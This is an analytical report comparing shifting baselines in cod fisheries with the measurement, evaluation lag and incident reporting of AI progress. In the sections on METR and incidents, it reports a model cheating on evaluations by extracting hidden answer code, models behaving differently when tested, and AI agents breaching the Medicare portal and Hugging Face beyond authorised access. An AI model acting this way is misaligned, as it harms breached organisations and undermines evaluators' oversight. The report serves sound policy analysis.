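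The way data are presented also affects how large a gradual change seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 people the history of an invented town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw only whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, while those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6. A repeat with 440 people gave the same pattern, as did an experiment with real lake and temperature records. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in July 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

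In a second experiment, 73% of those who saw the lake record thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither record contained one. Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a statistical model for detecting the point at which a series changes. In temperature data, the model can fit a gradual rise as part of the normal spread from year to year. A yes-or-no record has no separate measure of spread, so the model is more likely to identify a point at which the chance of freezing changed.

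The lake record therefore made people more concerned without giving them more information. People who saw it also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had not seen any temperatures. A yes-or-no record can help overcome habituation, but it may also make a steady trend look like a jump. Reference points in fisheries are yes-or-no measures too, because a stock is either above or below the line.

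### Reconstructing five centuries of cod catches

Historical records can correct a baseline if they are good enough. Schijns and colleagues tried to do this for northern cod with catch estimates covering 1508 to 2019. They argue that scientists should set the baseline near the start of fishing, because ignoring earlier catches can lead managers to set catch limits too high for a stock to rebuild. They estimate that yearly catches were 100,000 to 200,000 t from the early sixteenth century to the 1950s.

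They fitted a version of the Schaefer model to 512 years of catches and 37 years of research surveys. To represent depensation, their version multiplies growth by 4B/K when the stock is below a quarter of its unfished size (B/K < 0.25). At 10% of its unfished size, the stock grows at only 40% of the rate the standard model predicts. They concluded that if Canada had stabilised fishing in the 1980s, the stock could have kept supporting catches like those before the 1950s.

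The model needs assumptions about how depleted the stock was at several dates. Schijns and colleagues assumed it was at 90% to 100% of its unfished size in 1508, 40% to 90% in 1930, 10% to 40% in 1985 and 1% to 20% in 2019. They based these ranges on earlier research, and the software's default settings gave similar ranges in an analysis of data from 1970 onward. But these assumptions partly determine the result, so the model is weaker evidence of how far the stock fell than five centuries of data might suggest.

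The catch figures are also in dispute. Holm, Hayes and Nicholls (2022), in *Comment on "Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada"*, argue that catches were often much higher. For 1551 to 1600, the series relies on a guess in a single 1578 letter by Anthony Parkhurst, an Englishman who fished off Newfoundland. He put the French fleet at 150 of about 350 ships, or 43%. The series applies that share to every year of the half-century, scaling up French catches to estimate the total. The French figures came from a 1991 source whose author later revised them, in one case from 94 t to 940 t.

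Holm and colleagues estimate from customs, port and notarial records that catches around Newfoundland held at about 150,000 t for two centuries, rose to 400,000 t after 1740 and reached 600,000 t in the 1780s. These figures cover all of Newfoundland, a larger area than the northern cod's range, so they don't directly contradict the lower estimates. Holm and colleagues reply that the older sources are not detailed enough to separate the areas.

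If the higher figures are right, the stock may have been more productive than Schijns and colleagues believe, or crews fishing with hooks from sailing vessels may have depleted it before trawlers arrived. Holm and colleagues say only that such catches were "perhaps" sustainable, and ask for new modelling. The dispute casts little doubt on the size of the collapse after 1968, but it shows that historians can also move a baseline by finding better records.

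### How northern cod left the critical zone

Canada never stopped all fishing for northern cod. The government allowed a small inshore commercial fishery from 1998 to 2002 and a limited "stewardship" fishery from 2006. Schijns and colleagues suspect that such openings held back the recovery.

Canadian policy places each fish stock in a critical, cautious or healthy zone, and says managers should keep catches from a critical stock as low as possible. The limit reference point marks the top of the critical zone. For northern cod, Fisheries and Oceans Canada had set this limit at the average spawning stock of the 1980s, and in 2021 it estimated the stock at about half that size. In 2023 its scientists extended the assessment model to start in 1954 instead of 1983, and set a lower limit. The stock moved into the cautious zone, although it had grown little in the preceding years.

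The government reopened the commercial fishery in June 2024 with a TAC of 18,000 t and raised the TAC to 38,000 t for 2025. The 2025 figure was a seventh of the 266,000 t that Canada allowed each year in the mid-1980s, and less than 5% of the 1968 catch. The department's March 2026 assessment put the spawning stock well above the new limit.

The case for the revision is that a limit reference point should mark the size below which a stock struggles to replace itself, not the size people remember. The 1980s average was a stand-in, because the old model had no earlier data. A longer series lets scientists compare how many young fish large and small spawning stocks produced, and so estimate the stock size below which reproduction suffers. The revision differs from the forgetting that Pauly's hypothesis describes, because the department's scientists added almost thirty years of earlier data.

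Conservation groups objected that the government had reopened the fishery when the stock was barely above the new limit. The lower limit also leaves less room for error if small cod stocks grow unusually slowly, an effect called depensation that the assessment model did not include when Schijns and colleagues wrote. The 1980s stock was well below its historical size, so even the old limit was based on a depleted fishery.

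The revision fits Pauly's hypothesis in one respect, since a stock that counted as critical in 2021 became acceptable to fish without much growth. But the department made the change openly and gave its reasons, and other scientists can check it. A greater risk is that the public sees only the label. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who learn only that a stock has crossed a line may imagine a sudden recovery, even if, as in this case, the department moved the line.

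### Would people notice a shifting baseline in AI?

No published study appears to have tested for shifting baselines in how people perceive AI progress, so the claim that they exist rests on an analogy with fisheries. Computer scientists have long complained of an "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Their complaint is anecdotal evidence, about as strong as Pauly's story of the tuna.

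The conditions that Papworth and colleagues set could guide a proper test of shifting baselines among AI users. The first is easy to meet, because test scores show that AI systems have changed. Researchers could then ask people who started using AI in different years what the systems of 2022 could do, and compare the answers with published results. If newer users overestimated the old systems, that would suggest generational amnesia, with a "generation" lasting perhaps two years. To find personal amnesia, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly to see whether they forgot that the systems they used had once failed at certain tasks.

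Three kinds of behaviour in AI might count as shifting baselines, but each has an innocent explanation. Users may take a new ability for granted, perhaps only because they have learned to rely on it. Researchers retire tests, often because the best systems score near the maximum or the questions contain errors. Companies loosen safety standards, sometimes after finding that a rule was badly designed. These are shifting baselines only if the people involved have lost track of the earlier level or the reason for it. A company that publishes its old and new rules with an explanation resembles the Canadian cod scientists more than the young fishers of the Gulf of California.

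The speed of AI progress could work against habituation. People who judged AI against the systems of two years earlier would see more than a tenfold change, even at the slower of the estimated doubling times, 7 months. A change that large is hard to miss, whereas a fish stock that shrinks by 5% a year loses only about 10% in two years. AI progress would go unnoticed in the same way only if people's baselines moved within months. That may be possible for people who use AI every day, but Moore and colleagues' result for weather does not establish it.

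AI also has much better records than most fisheries. Developers and testers publish dated scores, so nobody has to reconstruct a 2023 model's abilities from indirect evidence, as fisheries researchers have done with old photographs and a merchant's letter. People who consult the scores can correct their impressions, as the English bird professionals may have done with survey data. McClenachan could compare fish across fifty years because the display boards stayed the same size, but AI tests are retired and replaced, and scores on the old and new tests are hard to compare unless some models have been run on both. If a developer withdraws an old model before anyone runs it on the new test, that comparison may no longer be possible.

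## Measurements of AI capability growth and of evaluation delay

The most widely cited record of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), METR gets most of its money from philanthropies, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits in return for help with testing. METR's results show how fast AI capability is growing (the doubling time D in the formula 2^(L/D)), and their publication dates show how far the measurements trail behind the models (the observation part of the lag L).

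### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times in which paid professionals completed it. METR runs each model six times on every task, and its curve of success against task length is logistic, which one can write as

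p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The professionals know little about a task before they start, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An employee who knew the project might need much less time. The curve also doesn't show how uneven models are. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

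Horizons also depend heavily on the type of work. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

Witkin (2026) objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These faults affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's professionals took twice as long as typical ones, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias varied with task length, which is possible because METR has timed people on few of the longest tasks.

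### Doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the doubling time for recent models was much shorter.

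The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Using METR's software data, AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

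| Tasks and success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Software, 50% | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Software, 50% | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Hacking, 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software, 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The 89-day figure is the least certain. METR gives no confidence interval for it, and METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made growth look faster although the models had not changed. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction reduced recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

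METR changed its tasks again in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months. Faisal adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Four months is therefore a reasonable round figure for the current doubling time, though it may be a little too long.

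The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's estimate, but the two are not fully independent because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own measurements.

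### Faster progress inside Anthropic

Those trends mostly leave out models that companies have built but not released. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, let METR study some of its unreleased models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow before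 October 2025.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. Its researchers were confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not started growing faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The two views are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without increasing training compute faster. Naam also points out that Anthropic started behind its rivals, so some of its gains came from catching up.

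Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Similarly, Department scientists outside the northern cod assessment group could not get the survey data.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. METR's report came out 13 months after the date from which it measures the faster growth. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because researchers can't distinguish a new trend from a single outlier until several more models have come out.

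### Where the tests run out

A time horizon is reliable only if the test includes tasks that the model fails. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper limit was loose because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

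On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same standard setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The June 2026 post on that evaluation gives three estimates of Sol's time horizon, depending on how the testers scored the cheating.

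| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which at four months per doubling equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of test scores that OpenAI supplied and partly because the long-term trend made a large jump unlikely. That judgement was reasonable, but relying on the trend resembles the way stock assessors fill gaps in recent data with average past conditions. If a model did jump well ahead of the trend, this reasoning would make testers slower to recognise it.

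AISI's hacking tests reached their limit at about the same time. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more. AISI can calculate a horizon only by capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), because success rates are too high without the cap. The cap keeps scores comparable over time, just as using the same net every year keeps a research vessel's catches comparable, but the scores understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

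### How long tests last

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) said that AI models master tests almost as soon as researchers introduce them. Three recent tests show how quickly tests now stop being useful.

| Test | Launch | Sign that it had reached its limit | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | July 2025 | 98% score, September 2026 | 14 months |
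| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzle environments | March 2026 | 99.9% score, September 2026 | about 6 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | METR's 16-hour warning, May 2026 | 14 weeks |

GPT-6 Astra achieved both scores, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 when the test launched. Epoch, which runs the test, corrected many faulty problems during those 14 months, so the questions changed over that period.

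Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software designed for it but 62.7% with the neutral version that the test's organisers use to compare companies. The lower score leaves room for the test to measure further improvement. The organisers also say that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world.

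Some tests stop giving reliable measurements before their replacements are ready. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and revised them in January and November 2026, at intervals of about ten months. If horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown more than fivefold between the two revisions. METR had no reliable measure of the longest horizons for more than six months, from the 16-hour warning in May until the November update. At the same rate, those horizons would have roughly tripled in that time.

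While METR was working on that update, critics asked why it had not moved faster. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 forum post, complained that METR had added few long tasks and would soon need tasks lasting from 16 hours to 5 days.

Timing people on tasks takes longer as models improve, because better models have to be tested on longer tasks. If METR timed three people on each of 30 tasks lasting 40 hours, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one full-time employee. Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the hours needed. METR can shorten the calendar time by hiring more people, but no single attempt at a 40-hour task can take much less than a working week. Estimating the times instead is faster but less reliable.

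### How long models wait for evaluation

Evaluating a model with an existing suite is much faster. METR's staff set up the model and its tools, try it on practice tasks, run the full suite, and check the results for cheating. They say the runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people must review suspicious results.

METR's public log gives the date it added each model. The table compares these dates with the companies' release dates for six models.

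| Model | Release | METR's horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

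The shortest delays are possible because companies sometimes give METR access to models before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and METR seems to have first published a horizon for it in its 20 November update, 78 days later. At a doubling time of four months, capability grows about 1.6-fold in 78 days. Public models have therefore usually been evaluated within one doubling time of their release.

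The table leaves out models that METR never measured. In early September 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons, and METR warned readers there not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The average delay can be short even when some models are never measured, which is why Liu's framework for governance lag counts coverage as well as speed.

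For a model that a company uses internally, the evaluation delay starts when training ends. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in 2026, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. METR's report of 5 November followed the first by more than three months and the last by weeks. It gave outsiders an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, but not a full public evaluation of each model.

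Evaluators depend on the companies for access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but that companies still decide who gets it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post on Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The comparison with fishery indices

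Scores on a saturated test barely change as models improve, much as hyperstable catch rates barely change as fish stocks decline. Regulators who see a model score 98% after its predecessor scored 96% may miss a large advance. Saturation is easier to spot than hyperstability, though, because the maximum score is known.

Unlike fish, an AI model can also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

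In another respect, AI evaluators have a large advantage over fisheries scientists, because they can build a harder test and run an old model on it. Nobody can resurvey the cod stock of 1986 with better equipment. Retesting the original model is better evidence than a hindcast, which can only infer a stock's past state. When METR reran its models in January 2026, the estimates for all five listed models from 2025 rose by between 7% and 55%. The earlier test suite had underestimated recent models, as stock assessments tend to underestimate growing stocks. METR reran only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

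### Capability or diffusion?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that capability is the right thing to track. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI affects society only after companies turn better methods into products and people change how they work to use them. There is a limit to how fast each step can happen, and safety requirements slow adoption further in areas such as medicine. They point to electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity because owners had to redesign their factories around it. If they are right, the effects of AI will spread over decades, and governments will have more time to respond than a four-month doubling time suggests.

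The adoption data support part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. More than half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That survey is old by AI standards, and the 700 million figure doesn't measure how much people's use has deepened since.

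Performance on real work gives the argument stronger support. Naam compares the benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, by his adjusted estimate, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Reluctance to adopt AI is unlikely to explain the gap, since AI companies are presumably keen to use their own products.

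Some of the gap comes from whose time the researchers count. An expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR hires, so METR might class a task as two hours long when an employee could do it in 12 minutes. Dividing by ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and people may disagree about whether a result is good.

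A gap of constant size would not affect the growth rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, benchmark doubling times overstate how fast AI is becoming useful. But a few months of data from one company are not enough to confirm that the gap is widening, and employees may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

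In its November update, METR also found a gap between models' performance on checkable tasks and on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

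Richard Hanania, who also sees AI as a normal technology, says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (2026) that people who share this view prefer market indicators to capability charts. Market indicators can show whether investors expect AI to raise profits, but they are a poor measure of harms to people outside the companies.

Diffusion matters less when a few people can cause the harm, because they do not need anyone else to adopt the model. In AISI's tests of simulated attacks on small company networks, Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. The model started with access to the networks, which had no active defences, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-protected company. But the capability they do show could become dangerous long before most businesses have reorganised around AI.

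AI research is another exception, because only the AI companies need to adopt the tools. If AI has already doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, that did not require adoption in the rest of the economy. Naam's data suggest that the models still fail at much of this work, but METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use them as assistants, which can speed up research even if the models can't complete long tasks alone.

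Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as filters that block phishing emails whoever wrote them, and that defenders can use AI too. This is a good argument where such defences already exist, but new defences also have to spread, and slow diffusion delays the protection they offer.

Encryption may become an example. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), reports that in December eight technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in breaking codes. He sees this as a warning about what AI may do, though he was still waiting for clear details. A single group could exploit such an advance, while every organisation that relies on the old encryption would have to replace it.

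## The dated record of AI incident reporting and rulemaking

Evaluations give an idea of what a model could do. Someone also has to notice when a model does harm, tell the people affected and, if necessary, change the rules. The recorded dates of several AI incidents in 2026 show how long it took to notice the harm and tell people about it, and the dates of laws in Europe and the United States show how long it took to change the rules.

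The tables below show each lag divided by doubling times of 4 and 7 months, which come from measurements by METR and AISI. This calculation does not measure harm.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time.

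Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the case using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

The email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

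Reports usually put the delay between the breach and the email at 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australian time, so the true gap was about 83 days.

OpenAI took up to 55 of the 84 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia, so observation lag may have been two-thirds of the total. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese complains about the late notice but also wants investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the breach.

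The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Under the framework, cases that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. Publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it would help attackers. That is a good reason to delay telling the public, but it does not explain why OpenAI took four weeks to tell the owner.

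### The Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

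The start date is debatable. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse the period from 7 July because many of the events that led to the attack took place before 11 July. OpenAI took 13 days to recognise what its agents had done if the count starts on 7 July, or 9 days if it starts on 11 July.

Some responses were fast. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in an incident, it announced tighter controls on its research systems and accepted that they would slow its research. By 28 July it had deactivated the unreleased model involved. The Press Trust of India reported that after another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and that by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents from the summer, which would make the response much slower.

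Fast reports are also less accurate. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face expanded its first account on 27 July and later corrected the length of the attack, the description of the affected data and the role of outside parties. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates OpenAI's full report and the METR and Redwood analysis to 26 August. The first report of an incident, like the newest estimate of a fish stock, is based on the least data, so a regulator needs the corrections as well as the early report.

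The Hugging Face case moved faster than the Medicare case largely because the victim was monitoring its own systems. OpenAI might also have caught the attack sooner with tools it already had. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight.

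### The lags in doublings

Two other companies disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September Google confirmed a breach from May. The table gives ranges for both because the exact days are uncertain.

| Interval | Days | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
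|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare: breach to discovery | up to 55 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Medicare: breach to email | 84 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Medicare: breach to public announcement | 98 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Hugging Face: attack to attribution | 9 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Hugging Face: attack to full report | 46 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Anthropic: earliest breach to disclosure | 91–120 | 0.75–0.99 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Google: breach to confirmation | 93–152 | 0.76–1.25 | 0.44–0.71 |

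Most of these lags are shorter than one doubling time, even at the faster rate, but they are long enough for a company to release a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after finding the Medicare breach and a week before telling Australia about it.

### The missing cases

These four cases are a small part of the total. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

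Four cases are too few for a reliable average, and the known lags look too short because they cover only incidents that have been disclosed. If an agent breached a website in mid-October 2026 and the agent's developer took 84 days to report it, the website's owner would not hear about it until January 2027. A list compiled in December therefore leaves out recent incidents with long delays, as well as incidents that nobody has discovered.

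The cases also influenced each other. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach, and Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the other lags might have been much longer.

Even a few cases can show that a leading AI company can miss a breach by its own agent for weeks, and that a government can miss it for almost three months. Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security concludes in Infosecurity Magazine that other organisations should assume they can't see what their agents do either, unless they monitor them as they run. But the Hugging Face case shows that a company can admit responsibility within a day of finding out.

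### When the reporting deadline starts

California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

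New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same computing threshold but a shorter deadline. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. In both states, the limit is 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

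The EU's incident-reporting rules are in a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's deadlines, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. Companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

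The next table applies these deadlines to the Medicare breach, assuming OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. None of the deadlines clearly applied in reality, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Time starts | Time allowed | Report due | Days after breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | 15 August | 58 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | 5 days | 17 August | 60 |
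| California | Discovery | 15 days | 27 August | 70 |
| What OpenAI did | | | 10 September | 84 |

New York's deadline would have required a report 12 days earlier than California's. But neither could have affected the first 55 days, because nobody at OpenAI had discovered anything yet. A deadline that runs from discovery shortens the decision lag but not the observation lag. It might even lengthen the observation lag, because developers that look less carefully have less to report.

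A deadline could instead run from the incident. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, although the law counts from discovery. If the 15 days ran from the incident, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due on 3 July, at least several weeks before OpenAI knew about the breach. Such a rule would penalise poor monitoring, but it would also penalise a careful developer for an incident that was very hard to detect.

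Lawmakers can deal with observation lag more directly by requiring developers to look for incidents. Companies that sign the EU code, for example, agree to monitor their models and to check police reports, news, social media and incident databases. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, explains the European Commission's reasoning that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be gone by the time a company learns of the incident.

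Both US laws also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Like yearly fish stock assessments, these reports do not depend on anyone discovering a problem. Developers can propose a different schedule, which New York's office must approve, while California requires only that the schedule be reasonable and that they notify the state in writing.

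### What counts as an incident

A short deadline has little effect if few incidents qualify. California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model. The third requires harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

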